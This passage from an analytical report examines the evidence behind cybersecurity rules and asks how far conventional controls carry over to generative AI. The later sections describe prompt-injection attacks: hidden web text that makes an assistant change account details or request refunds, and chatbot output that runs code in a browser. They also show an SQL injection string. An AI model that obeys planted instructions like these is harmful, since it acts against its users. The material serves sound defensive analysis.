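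Most certificate holders (82%) were confident that the controls protected them against common threats, but organisations without a certificate were about as confident in their own security. The evaluators attributed this to overconfidence among the uncertified, which may be right, though holders could be overconfident too. Holders also thought they would have introduced most of the controls anyway, with average ratings between 8.4 and 9.2 out of 10. The most common main reason for first getting certified was that government contracts required it. The surveys are poor evidence that a certificate prevents attacks, though they are good evidence that it is useful in business.

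Insurance figures are more direct evidence. Pye Tait Consulting quotes an estimate, based on claims from 2022, that certified organisations made 80% fewer claims than others with the same policy. Officials now use a figure of 92%. In a speech on the scheme's tenth anniversary, a UK government representative cited it and said that "we can now prove" the scheme improves security. The UK government's *Summary of research on the economic impact of cyber attacks* (2025) repeats the figure with a footnote to certification statistics and the scheme's website, but doesn't explain how it was calculated.

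Narayan (2025) also relies on the 92% figure in *Cybercrime*, a minister's written answer to Parliament. He says there that the government holds no data on whether certified organisations reported an incident in the previous year.

A difference of 92% is large enough that some of it may well remain in a fair comparison. To find out how much, researchers would need the number of policies, the claim rates and the size of the firms in each group. The government could answer much of the question by publishing these figures.

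### How the password rules went wrong

Password rules are the clearest case of a long-standing practice that was wrong. In 2003 Bill Burr, a manager at NIST, drafted an appendix on password strength for SP 800-63, the agency's guidance on electronic authentication. The appendix scored passwords in bits of entropy, a measure of unpredictability in which each extra bit doubles the number of guesses an attacker needs. The first character was worth 4 bits and each of the next seven 2 bits, so an eight-character password scored 18. A rule requiring capitals and non-letters added 6 bits, supposedly making the password 64 times as hard to guess.

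Burr had almost no data on real passwords. He later told the *Wall Street Journal* that NIST's own administrators had refused his request for some. The scoring drew on Claude Shannon's work from around 1950 on the predictability of English text. Organisations concluded from the guidance that passwords should mix character types and change regularly, often every 90 days.

In 2009 an intruder stole about 32 million passwords from RockYou, a maker of social media applications that had stored them in plain text. In 2010 Matt Weir and colleagues ran password-guessing attacks against this and other leaked collections and found that NIST's scores poorly predicted how well passwords resisted guessing. People met the requirements in predictable ways, such as putting the capital at the beginning and the digits at the end.

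Also in 2010, Zhang and colleagues ran an experiment on forced password changes using more than 7,700 old university accounts. Given an earlier password, they could guess the next one within five attempts for 17% of the accounts. With a copy of the scrambled password file, they could find 41% of the new passwords within about three seconds each.

NIST reversed its password advice in 2017. SP 800-63B said that organisations *should not* impose rules about character types or require regular changes, but had to force a change if there was evidence of a compromise. It also told them to reject passwords that appear on lists of common or stolen ones. Burr told the *Wall Street Journal* that year, "Much of what I did I now regret." The 2025 revision changed "should not" to *shall not* for both character rules and regular changes, and set a minimum of 15 characters where a password is the only protection.

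NIST deserves credit for withdrawing a popular rule, but it took 14 years to do so, and the old advice is still in use. Version 4 of the payment card industry's security standard keeps a password change every 90 days as one of two options for accounts that have only a password. The replacement rules rest on a better understanding than Burr had of how people choose passwords and how attackers guess them, but nobody has shown how many break-ins these rules prevent either.

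### What a trial of phishing training found

Phishing emails trick people into opening a harmful link or giving away a password. Many employers send staff fake phishing emails and show a training page to anyone who clicks. Unlike most security rules, this practice has been tested in a large randomised trial.

*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) analysed eight months of phishing exercises at UC San Diego Health, a large medical organisation. The study randomly assigned more than 19,500 employees to five groups. Four groups saw different kinds of training page after clicking a phishing link, and the fifth saw only an ordinary error message.

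Across the ten fake emails, the trained groups clicked 1.7 percentage points less often than the untrained group. Click rates varied far more by email, from about 2% for a request to reset an Outlook password to about 31% for a message about holiday policy. Employees also had to take a general security course every year, but how recently they had taken it made no significant difference.

The training pages had little chance to work, because staff completed only 24% of the sessions and more than half ended within ten seconds. People who finished an interactive session were 19% less likely to click on a later fake email, but they may have been more careful to begin with. Training did better in earlier laboratory studies, where volunteers often spent several minutes on the material.

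An employer would struggle to tell from its own records whether the training works, because only the people who click receive it. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) examined 17 campaigns involving 19,341 employees at a large research university. People who clicked on one fake email clicked on the next one 20% of the time, compared with 9% for those who had not clicked. Much of that gap reflected lasting differences between people. After adjusting for these, the researchers estimated that a click and its training page together made another click *more* likely, by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. They suggest that a mistake with no consequences can embolden people.

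A more favourable study, *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (Tóth and Dubniczky, 2025), followed more than 1,300 employees at 20 organisations for a year and reported that training halved successful compromises within six months. A fall over time is hard to interpret without an untrained group, because it can also happen when later emails are easier to recognise. The San Diego emails differed enough to produce a much larger change than a halving.

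The San Diego trial covered one organisation and counted clicks rather than break-ins. Training might also help in ways that click counts don't measure, for instance by getting staff to report suspicious messages sooner. The trial still casts doubt on Marsh McLennan's signal strength of 1.76 for phishing exercises, which would mean about 43% fewer incidents. A change of 1.7 percentage points in clicking could hardly produce that, so the figure probably reflects the kind of firm that runs exercises more than the effect of the exercises.

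### The case against whole frameworks

There is even less evidence about the outcomes of large frameworks and management standards than about those of single controls. In 2024, Timothy McIntosh and colleagues assessed four such frameworks and standards for use with language models, including NIST's Cybersecurity Framework and the international standard ISO 27001. They analysed the documents and consulted experts, which can show what topics a framework covers but not whether the organisations that follow it suffer less harm. Gandal and colleagues' study of the Israeli directive is one of the few that compared incidents.

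People who have to choose controls notice the gap. Indiana University's Center for Applied Cybersecurity Research (CACR) needed a workable standard for assessing the state's local governments. *Applying a Practical, Evidence-Based Approach to Cybersecurity Controls* explains that CACR's staff could not reasonably adopt any existing standard in full, so they gathered what systematic studies they could find. Certification to a security framework may not guarantee even basic controls. In a Pye Tait Consulting survey of 53 organisations certified to ISO 27001 but not to Cyber Essentials, 42% said they met only some of the Cyber Essentials controls.

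Defenders of frameworks reply that a framework is a way of organising work, not a treatment that a trial can test, because two firms can follow the same one and install quite different safeguards. Process-based rules also go out of date more slowly than technical ones, and regulators can check them more easily. Woods and Seymour's results give this reply some support, because how well an organisation ran a control seemed to matter more than whether it had the control.

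The reply is convincing for a firm that uses a framework to plan its own security, but much less so when a government or customer demands a certificate as protection against attacks. A government or customer that does this is assuming that certified organisations have fewer or smaller incidents, which researchers can test.

### Which conventional rules are well supported

The best-supported rules are to block outside access to whatever outsiders don't need, to quickly patch the flaws that attackers use, and to require multi-factor authentication. For each, the mechanism is clear and several sets of field data support the rule, though the effect sizes are uncertain. There is some disagreement about patching, which *Assessing Effectiveness of Cyber Essentials Technical Controls* (2024) found less prominent than earlier evaluations had.

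It also makes sense that monitoring and limits on administrator rights would work, but the field evidence for them comes mostly from questionnaires and a few commercial studies. In one study that Woods and Seymour review, ransomware victims with backups were no less likely to pay than victims without them. Victims that could recover their systems paid in 65% of cases, compared with 84% for the rest. A backup that nobody has practised restoring may be of little use, so checking only whether backups exist is probably the wrong test.

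Password rules that require certain types of character or regular changes are long established but lack good evidence, and organisations should drop them. Yearly awareness courses and the usual phishing exercises have not proved worth the time they take, although better versions might be.

The best rules are still not common practice, despite good evidence for them. Fewer than a quarter of the organisations in Marsh McLennan's data aimed to patch high-severity flaws within a week. Tenable's *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026) reports that organisations got worse at fixing known flaws in the same year that exploiting them became the most common way for attackers to break in. Tenable sells software for finding such flaws, but the figures come from Verizon.

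## What the generative AI rules are based on

Most security rules for generative AI are based on expert judgement and on earlier rules, many of which were also based on expert judgement. Drafting the generative AI rules involved reading the research, holding workshops and answering comments. Since August 2026, one industry list has also been based partly on incident records. None of the nine documents in the table below cites a comparison between organisations that follow its advice and those that don't.

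Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the US agency CISA and partner agencies published the first joint guidelines on AI security in November 2023. The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) followed with its *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* in January 2025. NIST is writing a Cyber AI Profile, which applies its Cybersecurity Framework to AI. China has a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, and the international standards bodies ISO and IEC have been preparing guidance numbered 27090.

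| Document | Authors and process | Main basis | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP Top 10 for language model applications | Volunteers propose risks and vote | Votes, with incident records at one-quarter weight | Third edition, August 2026 |
| NCSC and CISA guidelines | Government agencies | Earlier guidance on secure software | Published November 2023 |
| UK code of practice | DSIT and the NCSC, with a public consultation | The 2023 guidelines, literature reviews, interviews and a survey | Voluntary, published January 2025 |
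| ETSI EN 304 223 | ETSI committee, then a vote by national standards bodies | The UK code | Adopted December 2025 |
| NIST Cyber AI Profile | NIST and the non-profit MITRE, with workshops and comments | NIST's existing framework, literature and expert advice | Preliminary draft, with the next in preparation in May 2026 |
| NIST control overlays | NIST, with workshops and comments | Known attacks matched to existing controls | In stages, with final versions planned for 2027 |
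| GB/T 45654-2025 | China's cybersecurity standards committee | The committee's own 2024 technical document | In force since November 2025 |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | EU legislators | A general legal duty, with the detail left to standards | Law since 2024, with its standard still in draft in late 2025 |
| ISO/IEC 27090 | Experts from national standards bodies | Expert consensus | Still in draft in late 2025 |

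### OWASP's two lists

OWASP publishes one Top 10 for ordinary web applications and another for applications built on language models. The two look alike, but the web list is based on much more data.

OWASP's *The Ten Most Critical Web Application Security Risks* (2025) draws on test results from more than 2.8 million applications, supplied by testing companies and other contributors. They reported how many applications they had tested and how many had each type of flaw, regardless of how many times it appeared in an application. OWASP grouped the flaws into categories and added average scores, drawn from CVE records, for how easily attackers could exploit each type and how much damage it could do. The top category is broken access control, meaning flaws that let people see or do things they shouldn't. On average, 3.73% of the tested applications had at least one such flaw.

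OWASP took eight of the ten categories from these data and the other two from a survey of practitioners. Testers may need years to develop a reliable check for a new kind of flaw and run it on many applications, so a list based only on test results would always be somewhat out of date. Survey respondents, for example, overwhelmingly voted software supply chain failures a top concern. That category had the fewest occurrences in the data but the highest average scores for exploitability and impact.

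The test results show how common each flaw is in the applications tested, but not how often attackers exploit it or whether developers who follow OWASP's advice have fewer break-ins.

The list for language models started with far less. Steve Wilson, the project's founder, describes its origin in a chapter of his O'Reilly book, *The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications*. In spring 2023 he used ChatGPT to summarise research papers, gave it examples from the web list and asked it to draft a similar list for language models. He sent the result to Jeff Williams, who had written the first web list, without mentioning that a chatbot had produced most of it, and Williams encouraged him to continue.

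The project behind OWASP's list grew to nearly 500 experts, more than 125 of whom contributed actively. They wrote up 43 possible threats and cut them to ten in several rounds of voting, according to the list's introduction.

The second edition, in November 2024, again relied on brainstorming, votes and feedback from practitioners. OWASP (2024) added an entry on system prompt leakage partly because members had asked for one, though there had also been real cases. The project's first eleven sponsors were all security companies, and several sell protection against risks on the list. There is no sign that their money affected the ranking, but companies that sell a defence have a reason to think the threat is serious.

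The third edition is the first to use incident data in the ranking. The project collected 7,714 records from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms, and software classified the 6,639 that contained enough detail. According to the security company ReversingLabs, the vote still counted for three-quarters of the ranking and the incident data for one-quarter, because the project's leaders didn't want one unusual year of incidents to outweigh the practitioners' votes.

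This favours the vote. If both parts were scores out of ten, a risk with 9 from the voters and 1 from the records would get 0.75 × 9 + 0.25 × 1 = 7, while one with 4 from the voters and 10 from the records would get 5.5.

Prompt injection and misinformation are in roughly these positions on the real list. Prompt injection came first in the vote and stayed first overall, but it would have missed the top ten on incident data alone, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. Misinformation, meaning false or misleading output that looks credible, was near the bottom of the vote and near the top of the incident record. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) reports that it finished seventh.

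OWASP explains the low count for prompt injection by the effort that goes into stopping it: "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database". That may be right, but it resembles the excuses that Herley warned about, because a low count and a high count would both confirm that the risk is serious. The count would also be low if victims rarely noticed planted instructions, or if people reported the leaked data without learning what caused the leak. OWASP could test its explanation by predicting that applications with weak defences will have many more injection incidents than similar applications with strong ones.

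The gap for misinformation is easier to understand. Advait Patel, who created another OWASP project, told ReversingLabs that the vote reflects what practitioners worry about, while the incident data reflect what has caused harm. A chatbot can invent a fact without any attacker, so a database of AI harms will contain many such cases. Security specialists may reasonably see these cases as outside their field, though they become a security problem when an agent acts on the invented fact.

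The incident data also lack a denominator. OWASP can say what share of tested web applications had broken access control, but nobody has a comparable count of language model applications with and without each problem. Some records may not describe actual incidents, because vulnerability databases list flaws whether or not anyone has exploited them.

A ranking can also hide disagreement among experts. Excessive agency, which means giving a model more tools, permissions or independence than it needs, rose from sixth place to third. Larry Maccherone, founder of Lumenize, objected that restricting an AI system would leave it less able to find and close its own security gaps. The list does not mention this dispute. The case for restrictions seems stronger, at least for now, because they limit the damage when the model is wrong about what needs fixing.

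### From the 2023 guidelines to a European standard

Four of the best-known rule documents are successive versions of much the same advice. The November 2023 guidelines were written to align with existing guidance on secure software, including NIST's Secure Software Development Framework, and agencies from 18 countries endorsed them. According to DSIT's *A call for views on the cyber security of AI*, the UK government then based a draft code on the guidelines. It consulted the public on the draft in summer 2024.

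The government published the final code in January 2025 and then submitted it to ETSI as the basis for a global standard. ETSI published a technical specification, TS 104 223, in April. National standards bodies considered it from September to December, and ETSI adopted it as EN 304 223 on 8 December. The national bodies had until 30 September 2026 to withdraw any conflicting national standard.

Traces of this history remain in the text of ETSI's EN 304 223. It says it includes end-users as a group because "the voluntary Code" gives other parties duties towards them. That phrase refers to the British code, although EN 304 223 is no longer a code.

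The copying also goes in the other direction. In the press release for the code, DSIT (2025) promised to update it to mirror ETSI's eventual standard, which is itself based on the code. If the two texts match in future, it will be because each was copied from the other.

The government commissioned research for the code. Grant Thornton, an accountancy and consulting firm, and Manchester Metropolitan University assessed the risks to AI systems. According to DSIT's *Cyber security risks to artificial intelligence* (2024), they reviewed academic papers in one study and government and industry reports in another, then interviewed clients and experts. The AI security company Mindgard searched for recommended defences. Its *Cyber Security for AI Recommendations* lists sources including academic work, technology companies, government bodies, projects such as OWASP, news articles and technical blogs.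 NCSC's presentation *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice and Technical Standard* also mentions a survey of organisations.

These are sensible ways to find out which attacks researchers have demonstrated and which defences people recommend, but they can't establish how much a defence reduces harm unless somebody has already measured it. Britain has also asked Lancaster University to lead a review of AI security research. The review's lead author, Edward Austin, said that "more research is needed" to secure AI systems throughout their lives, according to Lancaster University's *Lancaster researchers identify ‘blind spots’ in AI security research*.

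DSIT's *Government Response on Cyber Security for AI* reports 123 responses to the consultation, mostly from organisations. 80% of respondents supported the government's overall plan, and between 83% and 90% supported each of the 12 principles in the draft code. This is good evidence that respondents found the code acceptable. But few of them were likely to object to a principle such as securing the infrastructure, so the figures are little evidence of whether the detailed provisions work.

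EN 304 223 has 13 principles and lists 25 related publications. Most are government guidance, standards or frameworks, and five come from Google, Cisco, Amazon, OpenAI and Nvidia. Two entries are different versions of the same NIST framework. None is a collection of incident data or a study of a control in use, although NIST's classification of attacks draws on technical research. For its principle on updates and patches, ETSI cites only guidance on auditing AI that the UK's data protection regulator produced in 2020, before ChatGPT was released.

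ETSI describes these references as links to relevant documents, so it may have had other reasons for individual provisions. But an organisation can't learn from the standard why it must follow a provision or what evidence would lead ETSI to drop it.

### How NIST builds its profile and overlays

NIST has been unusually open about its process. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) describes a concept paper in February 2025, a public workshop in April and three working sessions in August and September. These sessions covered securing AI systems, using AI for defence and resisting attackers who use AI. The team also reviewed the literature and consulted specialists, then published a preliminary draft in December.

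NIST's *Discussion Essay* (2026) reports that more than 1,400 comments followed. A second workshop in January 2026 and further working sessions in the spring helped the team prepare the next draft. The comments confirmed that organisations wanted practical guidance, and many included requests for more on agents.

NIST considered three ways to add material on agents to the profile: in a separate section, throughout the document, or only where agents raise distinctive problems. It preferred the last, partly because readers liked the draft's structure and partly because it wanted to treat different kinds of AI evenly. These are good reasons for organizing the document that way, but they aren't evidence of which controls work.

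The questions that accompanied the preliminary draft had a similar emphasis. Megas and colleagues asked reviewers how they would use the profile, which formats would help, which other publications it should cite, and what gaps exist between current practice and what AI needs. They did not ask for measurements of whether a recommended practice had reduced incidents. Reviewers could have volunteered such data, but they would have been more likely to provide it if asked.

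The control overlays have a more technical starting point. In an outline from January, NIST (2026) sets out three steps:

1. Take NIST's classification of attacks on AI and match the attacks to controls in SP 800-53, the federal catalogue.
2. Identify the controls that an organisation should already have, assuming that it meets the catalogue's baseline for systems of moderate impact.
3. Adapt the controls to an example of how an organisation might use AI.

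The examples for predictive AI are forecasting when machines will need maintenance and screening job applicants. One of the selected controls is least privilege, which means giving each user or program only the access it needs. The overlay extends this to models and to the software that trains and runs them. NIST's outline summarizes eleven sample controls. NIST proposes additional explanation for all eleven and a specific setting for one, but no change to the wording of any requirement.

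This method links each control to an attack, so if researchers later find that the attack works differently, NIST can look up which controls it chose for that attack. Choosing controls is still a matter of judgement, because matching a control to an attack doesn't show how often the control will stop it. The examples are also invented, so an organisation with a different system has to redo some of the analysis.

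NIST planned to start with predictive AI and end with agents, releasing drafts through 2026 and 2027. It hopes to finish the series in 2027 if it has the resources.

### China's numerical thresholds

GB/T 45654-2025 covers generative AI services for the public and is unusual in setting numerical pass marks. The standard largely carries over the tests in TC260-003, a technical document that the same Chinese committee issued in February 2024:

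| What the provider checks | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, by hand | 4,000 items | 96% acceptable |
| Training data, by software | 10% of the data | 98% acceptable |
| Answers to test questions | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable |
| Questions the service should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the service should answer | 300 questions | No more than 5% refused |

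The two refusal tests complement each other well, because a chatbot that refuses everything would pass the first but fail the second.

These rules are much easier to check than a requirement to "withstand" attacks, and the samples are large enough to be useful. If 90% of a service's answers are acceptable, a random sample of 1,000 will usually give a result within about 1.9 percentage points of that. A service with a true rate of 88% would have only about a 3% chance of passing.

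However, the 90% pass mark can't be justified by statistics. TC260-003 gives no calculation linking that figure to a level of harm, so readers can't tell what would be lost at 85% or gained at 95%. A 90% pass rate also doesn't mean that one answer in ten will be unacceptable in ordinary use, because the test questions are meant to provoke bad answers.

The tests also have a different focus from most of the Western rules. The Chinese word *anquan* covers both safety and security, and the test questions mainly concern forbidden or harmful content, including political content and discrimination. The Chinese standard has the clearest pass marks of the nine documents, but meeting them is little evidence that a service resists prompt injection. A service could pass every test and still forward a user's email on instructions in a stranger's message.

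### European law and the international guidance

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It names several kinds of attack that providers must address where appropriate, including data poisoning and inputs designed to make a model fail. "High-risk" is a legal category that covers uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, so Article 15 doesn't apply to every chatbot.

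The law sets no attack success rate and leaves the technical detail to standards. CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, have been drafting one on AI cybersecurity, prEN 18282, which was unfinished in late 2025. The high-risk duties were originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, partly because the standards were late. Until a standard is finished, a company has to decide for itself what "appropriate" means, and a regulator may disagree.

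ISO/IEC 27090 will offer guidance on threats to AI systems and won't contain requirements for certification. National experts write ISO documents and vote on them, so publication will show that the experts agreed on the guidance, but not that anyone has tested it in use.

### Whether agreement between the documents is evidence

The Western documents share much of their advice. They tell organisations to limit what an AI system can access, check their suppliers, keep records and test before release. This agreement is weaker evidence that the advice is right than it would be if each group of writers had reached its conclusions separately.

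Agreement among several groups is stronger evidence that a control works if each group judged it independently. Suppose a group of experts recommends a control 90% of the time if it works and 50% of the time if it doesn't. One recommendation then multiplies the odds that the control works by 0.9/0.5, or 1.8. If the odds were even, the probability rises from 50% to 64%. Recommendations from five groups that judged independently multiply the odds by 1.8⁵, or about 19, which raises the probability to 95%. But if four of the groups copied the first, the probability is still 64%.

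Real drafters fall somewhere between these cases because they can leave out advice they think is bad, but the overlaps are still extensive. The 2023 guidelines, the UK code, TS 104 223 and EN 304 223 were developed from one another, so they should count as little more than one opinion. ETSI lists the OWASP AI Exchange, an online guide to AI security, under ten of its 13 principles, and the 2023 guidelines under seven. Mindgard's review for the UK government also drew on OWASP. Contributors to the AI Exchange have supplied material for both the European draft standard and ISO/IEC 27090.

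Several of the rules also draw on NIST's work. The 2023 guidelines are based partly on its guidance on secure software. ETSI's references include NIST's AI framework and its classification of attacks, and the overlays start from that classification.

Some people work on more than one of these documents. The British government hired John Sotiropoulos, a security architect at Kainos, to write the *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice*. According to the guide, the code would become the basis for TS 104 223. OWASP says Sotiropoulos also co-leads its separate Top 10 for agents.

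It is reasonable for these documents to borrow from each other, because the field is small, good advice is worth copying, and companies would struggle if every agency invented its own terms. OWASP's 2026 list includes a table that matches its ten risks to nine other frameworks, which will save compliance staff a lot of work. The table shows that the documents cover the same subjects, but a reader could mistake it for evidence that they are right.

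The recommendations of least privilege are not independent either, even though they come from groups with different methods. OWASP's volunteers arrived at it by voting on risks, and NIST by matching attacks to controls, but all of them had already learned the principle from conventional security, where it has been standard advice since the 1970s. The better argument for least privilege is that it limits what a compromised system can do, which is true however many documents recommend it.

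### The case for relying on experts anyway

There was a good reason to write these rules without waiting for data. When Wilson's group began in 2023, companies were already connecting language models to their products, and developers had very little guidance. In ReversingLabs' *OWASP readies Top 10 for LLM app sec risk*, Wilson says the most important thing was to publish something that set out the main threats and the best ways to reduce them. The group gave itself eight weeks. A controlled study of outcomes would have taken far longer, and there were too few deployed systems to study.

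Evidence is also harder to collect for AI than for most software. Megas and colleagues observe that the weaknesses of AI systems depend more on context and are harder to identify, verify and document. OWASP still asks practitioners about risks that its data may miss even for web applications, where it has results from millions of tests.

This reply justifies writing rules early, because a developer who has to launch next month is better off with expert advice than with none. The reply is weaker when a government wants to make a rule compulsory or a supplier presents compliance as proof of protection. Both need to know how large the rule's benefit is, and expert judgement can't establish that.

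It also becomes weaker as data accumulate. Wilson said that 2026 was the first year in three that the project had enough incident data to influence the ranking. The votes and the incident records then differed sharply on prompt injection and misinformation. Either the experts misjudged these risks or the records misrepresent them, and a larger vote would not show which.

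## Which conventional controls carry over to generative AI

Many of the controls in the generative AI rules come from conventional network security, where good evidence supports some of them. That evidence carries over to a new kind of system only if the mechanism that made the control work is still present.

Multi-factor authentication stops a thief with a stolen password because the thief lacks the second proof of identity. Prompt injection gets around this control because an attacker who plants an instruction in an email never has to log in. Meyer and colleagues found that multi-factor authentication stopped 98.6% of attacks with leaked passwords, which is good evidence that it protects the accounts of people who use an AI assistant, but not evidence about prompt injection.

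A control can also work the same way as before but prevent a much smaller share of incidents. Suppose a control stops 99% of the attacks that use one route, and the blocked attackers give up. The control prevents about half of all incidents if that route causes half of them, but only about a tenth if it causes a tenth. If a control still works the same way, that is a reason to expect some benefit, but the old figures for the size of the benefit don't carry over.

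### Permissions, network limits and login checks

Least privilege carries over better than almost any other control. When an assistant requests a file, the file server checks the permissions of the assistant's account and refuses if they don't cover that file. Ordinary software makes the check, so no wording in an email can change the result. This protection is lost if the developer writes the limit only in the system prompt ("never open the payroll folder"), because the model may not follow it.

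Companies also grant permissions on the assumption that employees will mostly use them for the company's purposes. This assumption doesn't carry over to AI assistants, because an attacker can trick an assistant into using a legitimate permission on the attacker's behalf. Security specialists call a program tricked in this way a confused deputy. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) describes a website assistant that acts for logged-in users. Hidden text on a web page causes it to change a user's email address or request a refund. The website has no obvious reason to refuse, because the assistant is using the user's active session.

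Network restrictions work by blocking connections that nobody needs. They do little to keep planted instructions out, because these arrive through connections the company needs, such as incoming mail. Limits on outgoing traffic are more useful. If an assistant can connect only to approved addresses, it can't upload a file to an attacker's website, whatever the model produces. The limit fails if attackers can also use an approved address, as they can with a popular file-sharing service.

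Multi-factor authentication still protects an assistant's users and administrators. But an agent can't approve a login on a phone. It usually identifies itself with a secret key or an access token, and these have their own weaknesses.

### Input validation and the comparison with SQL injection

Input validation means checking data before a program uses it. It works well when a programmer can define acceptable data in advance. A date field, for example, can reject anything that isn't a date. But an email assistant has to accept ordinary language, and an attacker can phrase an instruction in endless ways. "Please send the signed contract to our lawyer" may be an attack in one message and a normal request in another. A filter can look for suspicious wording, but it has no definition of acceptable input to check against.

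Programmers found a way to stop SQL injection without having to recognise malicious text at all. Suppose a shop's website looks up orders by pasting whatever name the visitor types into a database command:

`SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer = 'Smith'`

Instead of a name, an attacker types `' OR '1'='1`. The command now asks for every order where the customer's name is blank or where 1 equals 1. The second condition is always true, so the database returns everyone's orders. A parameterised query prevents this as follows:

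1. The website sends the command with a placeholder where the name will go.
2. The database works out the structure of the command and fixes it.
3. The website sends the typed text separately.
4. The database looks for a customer whose name is literally `' OR '1'='1`, finds none and returns nothing.

With a parameterised query, the database parses the command before adding the attacker's text, so the text can't become part of the command, even if it uses a wording nobody has thought of yet. SQL injection still happens where programmers forget to use parameterised queries, but using one correctly permanently protects that query.

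A language model has no equivalent of a database's ability to fix a query's structure before adding user input. The developer's instructions and a stranger's email enter the model as one sequence of tokens, and any markers the developer puts around the email are just more tokens in that sequence.

In the NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, David C argues that comparing the two is misleading. Malwarebytes' *Prompt injection is a problem that may never be fixed, warns NCSC* (2025) notes that two years earlier the agency had said prompt injection might be the "SQL injection of the future". David C calls language models "inherently confusable" and wants ordinary software outside the model to enforce the limits on what the model can do.

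Singh and colleagues group the two attacks together because in both, a system treats untrusted text as instructions. This is compatible with the NCSC's view, because attacks with similar causes can need different fixes. The difference matters to a team that connects an assistant to its payment system expecting a similar fix to become available.

Future models may be able to keep instructions and data apart. Developers can already achieve some of that separation through the design of the whole system, and the NCSC cites work by Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH as an early example.

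Validation does carry over to the model's output. In another of Singh and colleagues' examples, a customer's question makes a bank's chatbot include program code in its reply. The website displays the reply without checking it, the code runs in the browser, and the attacker gains access to the session. The usual defences work here. The website can convert the reply so that the browser shows any code as plain text, and it can use parameterised queries when the model's output goes into a database request. These checks work because ordinary software can define the correct format, but they can't establish whether the user wanted to make a correctly formatted payment.

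### Patches, tests, inventories and logs

Patching works because the supplier corrects the faulty code, which removes the flaw from every computer that installs the correction. An AI assistant depends on ordinary code, such as web servers and the connectors to its tools, and the evidence for fast patching applies to all of it. Retraining a model, by contrast, only changes how likely it is to follow a planted instruction, so nobody can declare the weakness closed afterwards. Retraining may also change behaviour that customers relied on.

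Penetration testers attack a system with its owner's permission and report the flaws they find. In ordinary software, the same attack usually works every time or not at all, so repeating it once is often enough to confirm a fix. But a language model can respond differently to the same input. Suppose a planted instruction works 2% of the time and each attempt is independent. A tester who tries it 20 times has a 67% chance of seeing it fail every time (0.98²⁰). The tester needs 149 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it work at least once. A criminal who sends the same instruction to 10,000 assistants with this flaw can expect about 200 successes.

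Testers are still good at finding ways into a system, but measuring how often each one works takes automation. According to a presentation at one of NIST's *Cyber AI Profile COI Working Sessions* (2026), the agency's AI centre is developing automated attacks for its evaluations of agents. The results apply to the version tested, and a new model or system prompt may change the system's behaviour.

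A component inventory lists the software inside a product. When researchers announced the Log4j flaw in 2021, an organisation with a good inventory could look up which of its systems were affected. Inventories still work for the ordinary software around a model. Robert Saul, who leads an incident response team at Amazon Web Services, wants organisations to list models, training data and agents' tools as well, according to NIST's *Speakers, Presenters, Panelists*, a summary of talks at its May 2026 workshop. Such a list can show which products share a model, which helps when someone discovers an attack on that model, but it can't show whether an attacker has poisoned the training data.

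Logs let investigators reconstruct who did what. Ordinary software can still record every file an assistant opens, and the model can't alter the record if its account lacks permission. But investigators can't tell from the record why the assistant opened a file unless the log also includes the full prompt. Even then, running the same prompt again may produce a different action. At the workshop, James Perry, head of incident response at the security company CrowdStrike, described AI infrastructure as "ephemeral, often unlogged".

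### Human approval

In an approval step, software waits for a person to decide on a request. The software carries over completely to generative AI, but the review still depends on the person actually reading the request.

In the August 2026 NIST blog post *Back to the Future*, Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo compare agents' frequent permission requests to an attack on multi-factor authentication. In that attack, someone with a stolen password sends login requests to the victim's phone until the victim approves one. Agents that ask for permission too often can have the same effect, because users learn to click "allow" to keep the work moving. They mention a possible remedy in which the user approves a plan for the whole task. That reduces the number of requests, but each approval then covers more.

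If the model describes what the user is being asked to approve, an attacker who has misled the model may also influence that description. It is safer for the mail software itself to show the recipient's address and the attachment.

| Control | Why it works | Does the mechanism survive? | What breaks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | Software refuses requests outside the account's permissions | Yes | Misuse of permissions the assistant needs |
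| Multi-factor authentication | A stolen password is not enough | For people, but not directly for agents | Attacks that need no login |
| Network restrictions | Blocked connections can't carry attacks or stolen data | Mostly for outgoing traffic | Planted text in permitted traffic |
| Logging | Investigators can reconstruct events | Partly | Missing prompts and variable outputs |
| Patching | A correction removes the flaw | For ordinary software | Model weaknesses that no patch removes |
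| Input validation | Software rejects data outside a defined format | For the model's output, but not for the language it reads | No firm line between data and instructions |
| Penetration testing | Testers find flaws and confirm the fixes | Partly | Variable outputs and changing models |
| Component inventories | Owners can find affected systems | For software, and partly for models | Weaknesses that a list can't reveal |
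| Human approval | A person checks an action before it happens | Partly | Too many requests or misleading ones |

The conventional controls with the best evidence aren't the most useful ones against prompt injection. Quick patching and multi-factor authentication have good field data, but they mainly stop people from breaking in. Least privilege is more useful here but has weaker field evidence, so the case for it in AI systems depends heavily on its mechanism, which is limiting what a system can access and do. That is a reasonable basis for adopting it, because the mechanism is simple and doesn't depend on the model's behaviour.

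### What "standard cybersecurity practices apply" should mean

NIST is more optimistic than the NCSC about how much carries over. At a working session on 28 April 2026, NIST told participants that the controls for AI systems "will largely be similar" to those for any type of software. This is probably right about which controls organisations need, since they still need nearly everything in the table above. But similar lists of controls don't necessarily cover a similar share of the risk, because an organisation could carry over almost all of its controls and still have no reliable way to prevent prompt injection.

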